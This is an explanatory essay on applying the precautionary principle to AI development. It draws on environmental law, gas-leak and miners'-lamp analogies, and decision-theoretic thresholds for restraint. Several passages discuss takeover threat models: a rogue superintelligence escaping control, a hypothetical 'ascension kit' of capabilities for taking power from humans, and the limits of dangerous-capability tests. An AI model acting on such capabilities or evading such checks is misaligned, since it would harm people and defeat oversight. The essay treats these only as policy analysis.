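# The precautionary principle and AI: restraining development before harm is observed

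## What does the precautionary principle say?

The precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against a serious threat. Environmental lawyers developed it for pollution, where proof of damage tends to come only after the damage is done. Governments have since applied it to food, chemicals and genetically modified crops. In the debate over artificial intelligence, people use it to argue for restraint, which here means any measure that stops, delays, limits or sets conditions on building or releasing an AI system. Examples include a ban on training very large systems and a rule that a company must secure its computers against theft before it starts training one.

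AI systems have already caused familiar kinds of harm. Criminals use them for fraud, people have made fake sexual images with them, and by late 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) had caused real but limited incidents. Some of these harms were grave for the victims, but society could recover, and legislators can study what happened and change the rules. The precautionary argument about AI concerns catastrophic harm, which is so large or irreversible that society could not recover and correct its mistake. Nobody has observed such harm from AI, but acting only after it occurs could be too late.

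### From German clean-air law to Rio

The phrase "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and *Vorsorge* means roughly foresight or making provision. O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, trace the idea to a German tradition of good household management, in which the individual, the economy and the state manage change together. They date that tradition to the 1930s and the "heyday of democratic socialism", which is hard to reconcile with German history after 1933. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, gives firmer evidence by finding the Vorsorgeprinzip in the clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s. One such law was the Federal Immission Control Act of 15 March 1974. The Umweltbundesamt's *Federal Immissions Control Act Event* quotes its stated purpose, which was to protect people, animals,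 plants, soil, water and air from harmful effects and to stop such effects from arising.

The Umweltbundesamt's *Precautionary principle* (2021), a guide from Germany's federal environment agency, distinguishes precaution from danger prevention. Danger prevention obliges the state to avert damage that is foreseeable with a reasonable degree of probability. Precaution applies earlier, while knowledge of the nature, extent, probability or cause of the damage is still incomplete.

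Whether a measure counts as precaution or prevention depends on what people know at the time, so the same measure may be precaution in one decade and prevention in a later one. In its slides, the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013) classed action on asbestos in the 1930s as precaution, because people only suspected the risk, and action in the 1990s as prevention, because the risk was known by then. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, governments could have taken precautions against smoking in the 1950s and 1960s but did not, and by the 1990s they could only prevent a known harm.

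International bodies took up the idea in the 1980s, and their wording varied from the start. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, states that an activity should not proceed where people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects. In 1987 ministers from the North Sea states agreed that protecting the sea might require controls on the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. Three years later they dropped the words "absolutely clear" and promised action even where no scientific evidence proved a link between emissions and effects. The promise covered only substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things, so applying it still required some knowledge of the hazard.

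The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which came from the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. States are to apply this approach widely, "according to their capabilities".

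### Three texts compared

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that most versions of the principle share three elements: harm, uncertainty and action. We can therefore look in any version for a damage condition (how bad the possible harm must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence for it there must be) and a remedy (what measure follows). The table does this for Principle 15 and two later texts, the statement in the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN)'s *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) and the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). SEHN is an American organisation that convened the Wingspread meeting.

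| Text | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures |
| SEHN, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may still lack proof | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
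| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that may breach the level of protection the EU has chosen | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation that cannot settle the risk | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion and open to review |

Principle 15 rules out only one reason for delay, the lack of full scientific certainty, so a government that postpones a measure because it costs too much has not broken it. The European Environment Agency criticises the principle's "triple negatives" and offers a positively worded definition, under which the strength of evidence needed varies from case to case and decision-makers weigh the pros and cons of both action and inaction. Small changes in wording matter a good deal. The Convention on Biological Diversity, also from 1992, contains nearly the same sentence, but it requires only a threat of "significant reduction or loss" of biological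 diversity and omits the word "cost-effective".

The 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists who met at Wingspread in January 1998 wanted a stronger principle. They held that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt. Their statement does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective, and it places the burden of proof on the people proposing an activity. Decisions under the principle must be made openly and democratically, after examining the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

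The Commission wrote for officials who had to take decisions that courts and trading partners would challenge, and one of its aims was to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. It offered a procedure in place of a definition. Officials identify the possible harmful effects, commission a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible, and state what remains uncertain. Whether to act is then a political decision, and doing nothing can be a legitimate answer. If they do act, the European Commission set five conditions:

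- The measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, and must not aim at zero risk.
- It must not discriminate between comparable situations.
- It must be consistent with measures already taken in similar cases.
- Officials must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, including those that money does not capture.
- They must review the measure as the science develops.

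A total ban can fail the proportionality test, though the Commission accepted that in some cases it is the only possible response. A precautionary measure is provisional, but it lasts until knowledge improves rather than until a set date, so it can remain in place for decades if research stalls. The Commission also wanted officials to consider the views of a scientific minority, provided that the minority is credible and reputable. This matters for AI because researchers disagree about whether catastrophe is a realistic prospect.

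### Weak and strong versions

Legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted the many formulations of the precautionary principle into four versions. They come from environmental regulation, but each has a clear counterpart in AI.

*Non-preclusion* means that scientific uncertainty should not automatically rule out regulation. A government could set rules for AI training even though nobody has proved that training is dangerous.

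*Margin of safety* means that regulators hold an activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm. For AI, they might cap the computing power used for one system well below the level at which experts expect harm.

*Best available technology* means whoever proposes an activity must use the best safeguards that exist, unless they show that the activity poses no appreciable risk. An AI developer that can't show this could go ahead only with the strongest security and monitoring on the market.

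*Prohibition* means that the activity may not go ahead at all until its proponent has shown that it poses no appreciable risk.

The four versions differ mostly in their remedy, which ranges from permission to regulate up to a ban. All of them deal with a possible significant harm that science has not established. The weak version of the precautionary principle, non-preclusion, holds that uncertainty does not forbid protective measures. The strong version, prohibition, requires the activity to stop until its proponent shows it is safe. Principle 15 belongs with the weak version. Commentators usually classify Wingspread as strong, and its burden of proof supports that reading, but it calls for "precautionary measures" without saying that these must include a halt. The World Charter for Nature, ten years older than Rio, is a clearer example of the strong version.

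Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, rejected the strong versions of the principle as conceptually unsound and harmful to social welfare, and argued that uncertainty by itself does not justify precaution. He thought that, instead of waiting for proof, regulators should consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of gathering more information before a risky activity begins. Another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein, objects that the strong version contradicts itself because restraint also creates risks.

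The weak version faces the opposite complaint, that it is too mild to guide anyone. Hardly anybody argues that a government must have full proof before it acts, yet regulators have often behaved as if they needed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives asbestos as a case where regulators disregarded a possible harm because no causal link had been proven, and by the time the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. So the weak version gives some guidance, but not on which measure a government should choose or how much it should spend on it.

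### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of scientific certainty" covers several quite different states of knowledge, and decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has names for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy speaks of *risk* when a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes of an action and can put a probability on each. The standard method is then to multiply the value of every outcome by its probability and add up the results:

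EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here EV is the expected value of the action, each v is the value of an outcome, and each p is its probability. Under *uncertainty*, the outcomes are known but their probabilities are missing or too vague to use. Under *ignorance*, the list of outcomes is incomplete, so the sum is missing terms and nobody can tell which ones.

AI presents risk, uncertainty and ignorance. A bank with good records can estimate next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud, so those losses are a risk. The possibility that a future system will help somebody make a biological weapon is an uncertainty, because the outcome is known but there is no agreed probability. Ignorance applies to systems more capable than any yet built, which might do things nobody has anticipated. The European Environment Agency considers precaution most relevant where the ratio of knowledge to ignorance is low,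 and it counts emerging technologies among such cases.

Official texts differ on whether the principle covers ignorance as well as uncertainty. Under the European Commission's procedure, officials can invoke the principle only after someone has identified a potentially harmful effect. This works well when the effect is uncertain, but not when no one has imagined it. The European Environment Agency's definition does include ignorance, but this makes it harder to say when the principle does not apply, because every new technology might have effects that nobody has thought of.

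### The burden of proof

When evidence about a product's safety is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether the product can be sold. If critics must show that it is dangerous, it stays on the market, but if the maker must show that it is safe, it stays off. An AI system with inconclusive safety tests would therefore be allowed under the first rule and blocked under the second.

In most cases, European consumers and their associations must show that a product on the market is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, which legislators treat as hazardous until a company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The European Commission was willing to reverse the burden of proof for other products case by case but refused to make this a general rule. SEHN and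 the other Wingspread participants, by contrast, extended their statement to "all human endeavors".

German law takes a middle position that changes both the burden of proof and the standard of proof (how much evidence is enough). According to the Umweltbundesamt, the state needs only plausible or serious indications of a risk and does not have to be convinced that the risk is real. Whoever causes the concern must then refute those indications. A critic's vague fear is therefore not enough, but a company cannot prevail merely by pointing out that the evidence against it is incomplete.

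O'Riordan and Cameron saw both risks and benefits in placing a heavy burden on the proponent. They warned that formal duties of care, combined with strict liability for damage that nobody could have anticipated, "could throttle invention, imagination and growth", but they also thought that such duties, used creatively, might push inventors towards better technology. How heavy the burden is depends largely on whether the proof can be obtained. A drug company knows which trials it has to run, but requiring a developer to prove that an AI system is safe, when no accepted method for proving it exists, effectively bans the system.

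### Control early or control late

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but cannot foresee the effects that would make a change worthwhile. By the time those effects are plain, the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. One response is precaution, which means acting early and accepting that some of the measures will turn out to have been unnecessary.

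Collingridge himself preferred what he called intelligent trial and error, in which people introduce a technology in small steps, keep it flexible, and make sure that mistakes do little damage and can be learned from quickly. This policy is attractive wherever society can survive the first serious mistake.

Two rival principles emphasize the downsides of restraint. The innovation principle, which industry groups promoted in Brussels in the 2010s, calls for lawmakers to assess the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new rule. The philosopher Max More's proactionary principle holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. It requires those who want a restriction to justify it and to take into account the benefits it would prevent.

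For AI, "early" and "late" correspond to stages in making a single system. The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Building one starts with a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text and other data well. Further training turns it into a useful assistant or agent. At the training stage, a government could cap the computing power, or require a licence or certain safeguards before the run begins. But developers cannot know in detail what a model will be able to do before they have trained it, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

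Testing begins during training and continues after it. Staff and outside specialists run dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as planning an attack on a computer network. Restraint can mean making these tests compulsory or making the next step depend on the results. The model already exists by then, so someone could steal it, and employees may be using it for their own work before customers do.

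A company can release a model more or less openly: it can give access to a few selected partners, sell the model as an online service that it can monitor and restrict, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Regulators can set conditions on each kind of release, and some already do, as in the EU's AI Act. The company can withdraw the model as long as it keeps the weights on its own machines. Once it publishes them, copies spread to computers that neither the company nor a government controls, and nobody can recall them.

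## What does the gas-leak analogy argue, and how far does it fit AI?

People who want restraint in AI often explain the precautionary principle by saying that someone who suspects a gas leak does not strike a match to find out. This analogy has no known author, but similar ones have been published. In *AGI risk*, the pseudonymous writer technicalities (2021) uses a landmine instead. Someone unsure whether there is a mine ahead does not step forward, and the writer thinks the same caution should apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

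Most listeners accept the conclusion about the match before anyone has stated the premises. Written out, there are five:

1. A dangerous condition may already be present.
2. The next act could set it off.
3. Nobody could undo the damage.
4. Holding back is cheap and short.
5. There is a safe way to check, after which people can carry on as before.

The conclusion is that nobody should strike the match until somebody has checked for gas.

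### From the premises to the conclusion

Let g be the chance that gas is present, s the chance that the match ignites it if it is, D the size of the loss, and c the cost of waiting for a check. If the check is reliable, waiting is the better choice whenever

g × s × D > c

Premises 1 and 2 make both probabilities greater than zero, premise 3 makes D large, and premise 4 makes c small. Nobody needs exact figures for the gas leak, because c is an hour with a torch and D is the destruction of a house with people in it. The next section takes up the harder question of how small the probabilities can get before restraint stops being worthwhile.

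The argument would hold without premise 3, irreversibility, since a big enough loss justifies waiting an hour even if insurance would cover all of it. Irreversibility matters because it rules out the trial and error that Collingridge recommended.

The argument depends heavily on premise 5, which is easy to overlook. If the householder has no gas meter and no plumber, and the gas has no smell, the householder learns nothing by waiting an hour and faces the same gamble afterward. The choice is then between taking the gamble at some point and never lighting a flame in that house again. Never lighting one is justified only if the expected loss outweighs everything fire would have been useful for, which is far more than an hour's inconvenience. A pause can still make sense if somebody uses it to try to invent a gas meter, but the case for it then depends on how likely they are to succeed.

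### Striking the match and searching with it

The household rule contains two pieces of advice that lead to different policies. "Do not strike the match" warns against a risky act that somebody wants to perform for its own sake, such as lighting the stove. "Do not look for the leak with a match" warns against a method of investigation that causes the danger it is meant to find.

For AI, "do not strike the match" is an argument against building or releasing certain systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) takes this side, arguing that society should "close the gates" to AGI and to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and build other things instead.

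The warning "Do not look for the leak with a match" applies to researchers, including those who work on safety. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* compares some of their work with gain-of-function research in biology, where scientists alter a pathogen to give it a new ability, such as infecting another species, in order to learn which mutations to fear. The post describes a hypothetical "ascension kit", a set of capabilities that would let a model take power away from humans. Researchers who design a test for such a kit need something to try the test on, and building even part of a kit looks like the experiment people were worried about. But if nobody may build one, safety researchers might have to get everything important right the first time, without experiments to guide them.

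One reply to the post narrows the problem to particular abilities. Concern about gain-of-function work in biology covers functions such as how easily a disease spreads, not bacteria that gain the ability to make insulin. The AI counterpart would be a list of abilities that nobody should train on purpose, such as finding unknown flaws in software. This works as long as developers choose what their models learn, but frontier models also pick up abilities that nobody selected. For the most capable systems, a training run is therefore a way of looking for the leak and could also be the match that ignites the gas.

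How closely training a model resembles lighting a match near a gas leak depends on what happens between training and release. A developer can argue that an unreleased model on a guarded machine is contained, like a flame in a laboratory. Critics respond that the model could be stolen, or that the developer's own staff could use it before release.

### How AI compares with a leaking kitchen

Experts agree on how gas explodes, but not on how AI would cause a disaster. Methane is explosive when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the air, according to Edwards in *The Miners' Safety Lamp*. For AI, Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would give to whoever has it, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Many other warnings concern a "rogue" system that escapes human control. Nielsen thinks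 that people who find the rogue system implausible have mistakenly dismissed the whole risk. A sceptic can fairly answer that if experts cannot agree on how AI would cause a disaster, they have weak grounds for suspecting that it could. The best reply is that the risks from separate routes to disaster add up, so refuting one route lowers the total risk but leaves the rest in place.

Gas also has an accident record. Fire services can count explosions and estimate how often a leak causes one, but there is no such rate for AI catastrophes because none has happened. The available substitutes are poor. *AGI risk* multiplies three median answers from a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers: 75 per cent for AGI within a century, 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome, and 75 per cent for safety being at least as hard as building the capabilities. The product is just under 3 per cent. The author calls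 the multiplication illicit and the evidence weak, and accepts that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 90 per cent. Opponents of restraint object that the estimate is based on opinions. Supporters reply that it is unreasonable to ask for accident statistics when even one accident would be unacceptable.

Methane does not explode in air below a concentration of about 5 per cent, so striking a thousand matches safely at 4 per cent is no evidence that striking one at 6 per cent is safe. Companies have released many generations of AI models without catastrophic harm. If the danger from AI also has a threshold, that record is weak evidence that the next model will be safe. The record is much stronger evidence if the danger rises smoothly with capability, because a catastrophic model should then be preceded by models that do serious damage. Nobody has shown which is true, and I expect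 much of the disagreement about the analogy depends on this.

Some critics accept that AI may become dangerous enough to fit the analogy but doubt that it is yet. In 2025 the American think tank Brookings argued in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks from AI. It also accepted that measures to protect human safety will become necessary as systems approach human-level general intelligence. Brookings and the advocates of restraint therefore differ mainly over timing, and a 2025 judgement about timing needs checking against what models can do now.

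It is also unclear which act in AI development corresponds to striking the match, which is easy to identify in a kitchen. It might be the training run, the decision to give a model access to the internet, or the publication of its weights. A government that restrains the wrong step imposes a burden and gets little protection. Those who favour restraint can answer that this is a reason to put safeguards on several steps, but doing so increases the burden, which matters for premise 4.

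Harm from AI may be even harder to reverse than harm from a gas leak. Premise 3 holds for catastrophic harm by definition, but it is an open question whether AI can cause such harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the race towards superintelligence, think it can. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that once a rogue superintelligence exists, humanity has essentially already lost. One reply is that a company can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own machines, and that most of the harms seen so far have been recoverable. This is a good reply for today's models, but it assumes that the people in charge will notice the problem in time and still be able to act.

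The analogy fits worst on how much restraint gives up. The householder loses almost nothing by leaving a match unlit, but a long halt in AI development would delay whatever medicines, scientific results and income the halted systems would have produced. The householder is also the only person holding a match, while several companies and countries are building frontier models, so one developer's restraint may not prevent the harm. Supporters of restraint have two decent answers. Restraint covers a range of measures, and some, such as guarding a model against theft, sacrifice far less than not building it. There may also be an AI equivalent of the torch, which is roughly what Aguirre has in mind when he asks what to build instead.

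The analogy also assumes that the danger can be checked and repaired. A householder can smell the gas, call a plumber and light the stove again that evening. AI developers have dangerous-capability evaluations, which can find some dangers but cannot yet show that a model has none, and they have no agreed way to repair a model that turns out to be dangerous. Opponents of restraint conclude that a pause "until it is safe" would in effect be a permanent ban. Supporters conclude that the first task is to build a test that can show a model is safe, and that the lack of one is a poor reason to proceed. The derivation above partly supports both sides. It implies that a pause only postpones the gamble unless it comes with a plan for finding out more, in which case the pause is worth about as much as the plan.

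### What an analogy can prove

An argument by analogy starts from a case where people agree and moves to one where they do not, arguing that the two are alike in the ways that matter. The gas leak in the kitchen is a counterexample to the claim that nobody should ever hold back from an act until science has shown it to be harmful. One counterexample refutes a universal rule, so the gas leak establishes the weak version of the precautionary principle.

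The analogy can also make people be more specific, because someone who wouldn't light a match near a suspected gas leak but would go ahead with a risky AI system has to say how the two cases differ. The previous section of the argument gives several possible differences, mainly what would be lost by waiting and the lack of a reliable check.

The gas-leak analogy cannot show how likely a future AI system is to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who doubts the danger can choose a different analogy, such as a man who never cooks because there might be gas he cannot smell. *AGI risk* acknowledges this limit, describing its contents as mostly analogies and philosophy rather than strong evidence.

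The example of the man who never cooks also shows that the original story assumes the person already suspects a leak, usually because of the smell. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether there is any comparable sign of danger.

### New London, 1937

Natural gas has no smell of its own, and in March 1937 a leak went unnoticed and exploded, killing about 300 people at a school in New London, a town in the East Texas oilfields. According to Brown (2024), in *Texas Tragedies That Inspired Innovation*, the school district was one of the wealthiest rural districts in the United States and had spent close to a million dollars on the building. To save money, the school board cancelled its gas contract and tapped a line of residue gas, a byproduct of oil extraction that oil companies ordinarily burned off as waste. Many others near the oilfields did the same. The switch saved $300 a month,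 according to Texas Public Radio's *Remembering the New London School Explosion* (2012).

The connection to the line was faulty, and gas leaked into the crawlspace under the school and collected there and in the walls. On 18 March a spark from an electric sander in the wood shop ignited it, and the explosion destroyed the building. The state's memorial marker, transcribed in the Texas Historical Commission's *New London School Explosion*, gives an estimated 296 immediate deaths and a final total of 311. Other estimates go as high as 319. Texas Public Radio explains that an exact count is impossible because the town was full of transient oil workers and the blast destroyed the school's records.

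The household rule did not help here because it applies only when somebody suspects gas, and apparently nobody did. The one sign was that pupils had complained of headaches for some time, as the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *What is that smell?* notes, but headaches have many causes and the school paid them little attention. *What was the 1937 Texas School Explosion?* quotes a court of inquiry that later described the officials as average people who could not "visualize a danger or a hazard". Even a teacher who took great care with matches would probably not have realized that a sander could also ignite gas.

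The school lacked a detector, meaning a test or instrument that shows a danger is present before it does harm. Detectors for gas had existed for decades by then. The gas that European cities made from coal stank naturally because it contained sulphur compounds, so its users were warned of leaks without anything being added. *Natural gas odorization*, by Tenkrat, Hlincik and Prokes, credits a German named von Quaglio with the first deliberate odorization, in the 1880s, when he added ethyl mercaptan, a foul-smelling sulphur compound, to another manufactured gas. Many German towns adopted the practice after the First World War, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2018). In the United States, the federal Bureau of Mines published a paper by Katz and Allison (1920), *Stenches for detecting leakage of blue water gas and natural gas*, seventeen years before the explosion. By 1931 the Bureau had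 compared smells with substances that sting the eyes or cause sneezing, and had found ethyl mercaptan the most effective at getting people to complain of leaks, according to Dunn's *Fuel Gas Odorization* (2016).

So American officials knew which substance worked six years before New London, but no state required it. Texas became the first to do so. Within weeks of the explosion, its legislature passed a law that, according to the Nebraska State Fire Marshal's *Natural Gas Odorization*, gave the state's Railroad Commission the power to make rules on odorizing gas. Other states followed, and the federal government now has its own rule. The eCFR's *Odorization of gas*, part of the US federal regulations, requires that a person with a normal sense of smell be able to detect gas readily at one-fifth of the lowest concentration that can explode. That is about 1 per cent gas in air, which gives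 people time to open a window and leave.

The smell is an imperfect detector, so a dangerous leak can go unnoticed. ASME's *Meter-type Gas Odorizer* records that early machines for adding the smell coped badly with changes in flow and pressure, although better ones had helped to give natural gas a reputation as a safe fuel by the end of the Second World War. People also differ in how reliably they notice the smell. *Smell of danger*, a study of bottled gas, points out that laboratory tests have tended to leave out people with a poor sense of smell, and that some people who can smell the warning when told to sniff for it do not notice it otherwise. Elderly men seem especially prone to this.

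For AI, New London supports a different policy from the household rule. Gas companies add odorant to all their gas, whether or not anyone suspects a leak, and the nearest counterpart is a requirement to test every frontier model, including those that seem harmless. The case also shows how long a known safeguard can go unused while nothing has gone wrong. Texas could still pass its law after the disaster because the explosion, though terrible, destroyed only one school. Legislators could not count on having that chance after catastrophic harm from AI.

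### The miners' lamp

Coal miners could not follow the household rule even when they knew gas was there. They needed light to work, and the gas, mostly methane and known as firedamp, seeped out of the coal, so nobody could repair the leak. Before safety lamps, some pits had a man in wet wool or leather creep forward and deliberately ignite the gas with a candle on a stick.

After an explosion killed 92 men and boys at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, in 1812, local campaigners asked scientists for help. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy and the colliery engineer George Stephenson each produced a safety lamp. Davy surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze. Air and methane could pass through it, but the gauze absorbed so much heat from the burning gas that the flame could not ignite the gas outside. Adams, in *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp*, also calls the lamp "first and foremost a methane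 detector", because the colour and shape of the flame show how much gas is in the air. In effect, miners could look for a leak with a match, as long as the match stayed inside the gauze. Developers rely on the same idea when they test an AI model's dangerous abilities on a sealed-off computer.

Whether the lamp made mining safer is still disputed. Edwards writes that explosions increased after its introduction. Mine owners reopened dangerous pits and put off installing equipment to extract the gas, while the gauze rusted in wet conditions and strong air currents made the lamps unsafe. The National Coal Mining Museum for England also says that miners were encouraged to work in deeper and gassier seams, and that the light was so dim they were tempted to open the lamp. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions*, an old press report, describes miners in one pit who trusted the lamp far too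 much, treating it as a kind of charm.

The historian James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, accepts that the lamps opened up deeper seams with more firedamp, but judges them more favourably. In the coalfield of north-east England, miners killed per million tons of coal rose steeply before 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards, and then declined slowly, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95.

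These accounts can both be right, because they measure different things. If output triples while deaths per ton fall by half, total deaths still rise by half. Deaths per ton can also fall because each miner digs more coal, even if his own risk of being killed stays the same. Neither measure shows what would have happened without the lamp, since owners might have sent men into the deep seams anyway. The sources agree that the lamp made gassier seams workable, and the evidence for this seems good.

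This matters for premise 5, under which the check changes nothing else. That is true in the kitchen, where the householder checks for gas and then lights the same stove as before, but in the mines the lamp changed where people worked. Nielsen makes a related complaint that much well-meant research on alignment (trying to make AI systems do what their developers intend) speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A trusted test for dangerous AI could have the same effect if companies took it as a reason to build systems they would otherwise not have built. Whether people ended up safer would then depend on how much further the companies went and how often the test missed a danger.

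## How likely must a disaster be before restraint is justified?

The gas-leak argument did not establish how small the chance of disaster can get before waiting stops being worthwhile. In decision theory, this threshold is a break-even probability. Suppose a government must decide whether a company may train or release an AI system that is either dangerous or safe. The government could make a miss, allowing a dangerous system and causing a loss L from the disaster, or a false alarm, blocking a safe system whose benefits, C, people then forgo. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous.

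| | System is dangerous (probability p) | System is safe (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Lose L | Lose nothing |
| Restrain | Lose nothing | Lose C |

Proceeding has an expected loss of pL, and restraint has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Restraint is the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If the disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as needless restraint (C = 1, L = 1,000), the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If it would be only 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured C or L for AI. Two people can therefore agree that the chance of disaster is 1 per cent and still disagree about restraint, because they disagree about how much worse the disaster would be than needless restraint.

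C also depends on the measure. If guarding models against theft costs a hundredth as much as a ban (C = 0.01, with L still 1,000), the threshold falls to 0.001 per cent. Asking whether "precaution" is justified therefore makes little sense until somebody names a measure. The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If it would avert only a tenth of the loss, L in the formula falls from 1,000 to 100, and the threshold for C = 1 rises from 0.1 to about 1 per cent.

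### What evidence adds

Governments usually have some evidence when they decide. Signal detection theory extends the formula to cases where a test gives some information but not certainty. The theory grew out of work on radar, where operators had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. A regulator looking at an AI system's test results has much the same problem.

The theory relies on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting a certain test result from a dangerous system divided by the probability of getting it from a safe one. Restraint is the better choice when

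likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (C / L)

where p is now the probability of danger before the test. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Multiplying the earlier odds of danger, p/(1 − p), by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, and restraint pays when those exceed C/L.

If p is again 1 per cent and L is 1,000 times C, the right-hand side is about 0.1, so the government should hold the system back unless the result is at least ten times as likely to come from a safe system as from a dangerous one. If L is only 20 times C, the right-hand side is about 5, and the government should let the system through unless the result is at least five times as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a safe one. The costs and the starting probability therefore determine the burden of proof, which lawyers usually treat as a separate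 choice.

The best policy also depends on how well the test separates safe systems from dangerous ones. Suppose that the scores of each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, that p is 1 per cent and that L is 1,000 times C. With a poor test, where the peaks of the two curves are one standard deviation apart, the policy with the lowest expected cost holds back about 96.5 per cent of safe systems and approves about 0.25 per cent of dangerous ones. If the peaks are three standard deviations apart, it holds back only 23 per cent of safe systems, and the total expected cost falls by about two-thirds. But it also approves about 1.2 per cent of dangerous systems, nearly five times as many as before, because a better test makes it worthwhile to approve more systems overall. Similarly, some mine owners used the safety lamp to work seams that had previously been considered too dangerous.

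A middle zone lies between the clear cases for restraint and the clear cases for permission, where a realistic test result could tip the decision either way. In this zone it is best to wait and monitor, keeping any use of the system small while evidence comes in. The zone shrinks as the test gets worse. If the test is useless, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the formula reduces to p > C/(C + L). A slight disagreement about costs can then lead one group to favour a ban and another to favour no rules at all. The model describes one decision at one date, so it is not enough to show that waiting is worthwhile, which depends on whether better evidence is likely to arrive.

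### Two principles from one formula

Signal detection theory can also reconcile the weak precautionary principle with a weak innovation principle, under which lawmakers should count the benefits that a new rule would prevent. If a miss would do so much harm that no realistic test result could justify permitting the system, the government should restrain it without waiting for science to settle the matter. The government should likewise permit a system immediately when false alarms would be the main harm and no realistic result could justify restraint. Under both principles, uncertainty is not a reason for delay, and a regulator can hold both because they apply to different harms and probabilities.

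The strong forms can't be reconciled in this way. Refusing to trade any risk to human survival for any benefit in effect makes L infinite, so the threshold drops to zero and even the slightest chance of disaster requires a halt. C becomes infinite if someone places unlimited value on the freedom to innovate, and then nothing less than certain disaster would justify a rule.

This reasoning gives some support to regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product briefly and on a small scale under a regulator's supervision. These limits keep L small enough for the decision to stay in the middle zone. A sandbox suits an AI tool that reads scans in a few hospitals, because the regulator can list what might go wrong there. It suits a frontier model much less well, because people can use a general-purpose model in so many ways, alone or with other tools, that nobody can list all the possible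 harms.

### The case for a low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as fearmongering. In his view, the editors had too little expert support to rule out the risk with the confidence that requires. Price thinks catastrophic risk from AI calls for the standard used in emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing one, rather than that of criminal courts, which accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent.

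Price compares the safety of the space shuttle with that of commercial aviation. Before the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

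His argument makes a convincing case for investigating the risk, because investigation costs little and a small C means a low threshold. It gives less support to a halt, which costs much more. The aviation figure is also hard to apply because it is a rate per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Early aeroplanes were allowed to fly before they were that safe, and airlines reached the figure after decades of accidents and improvements.

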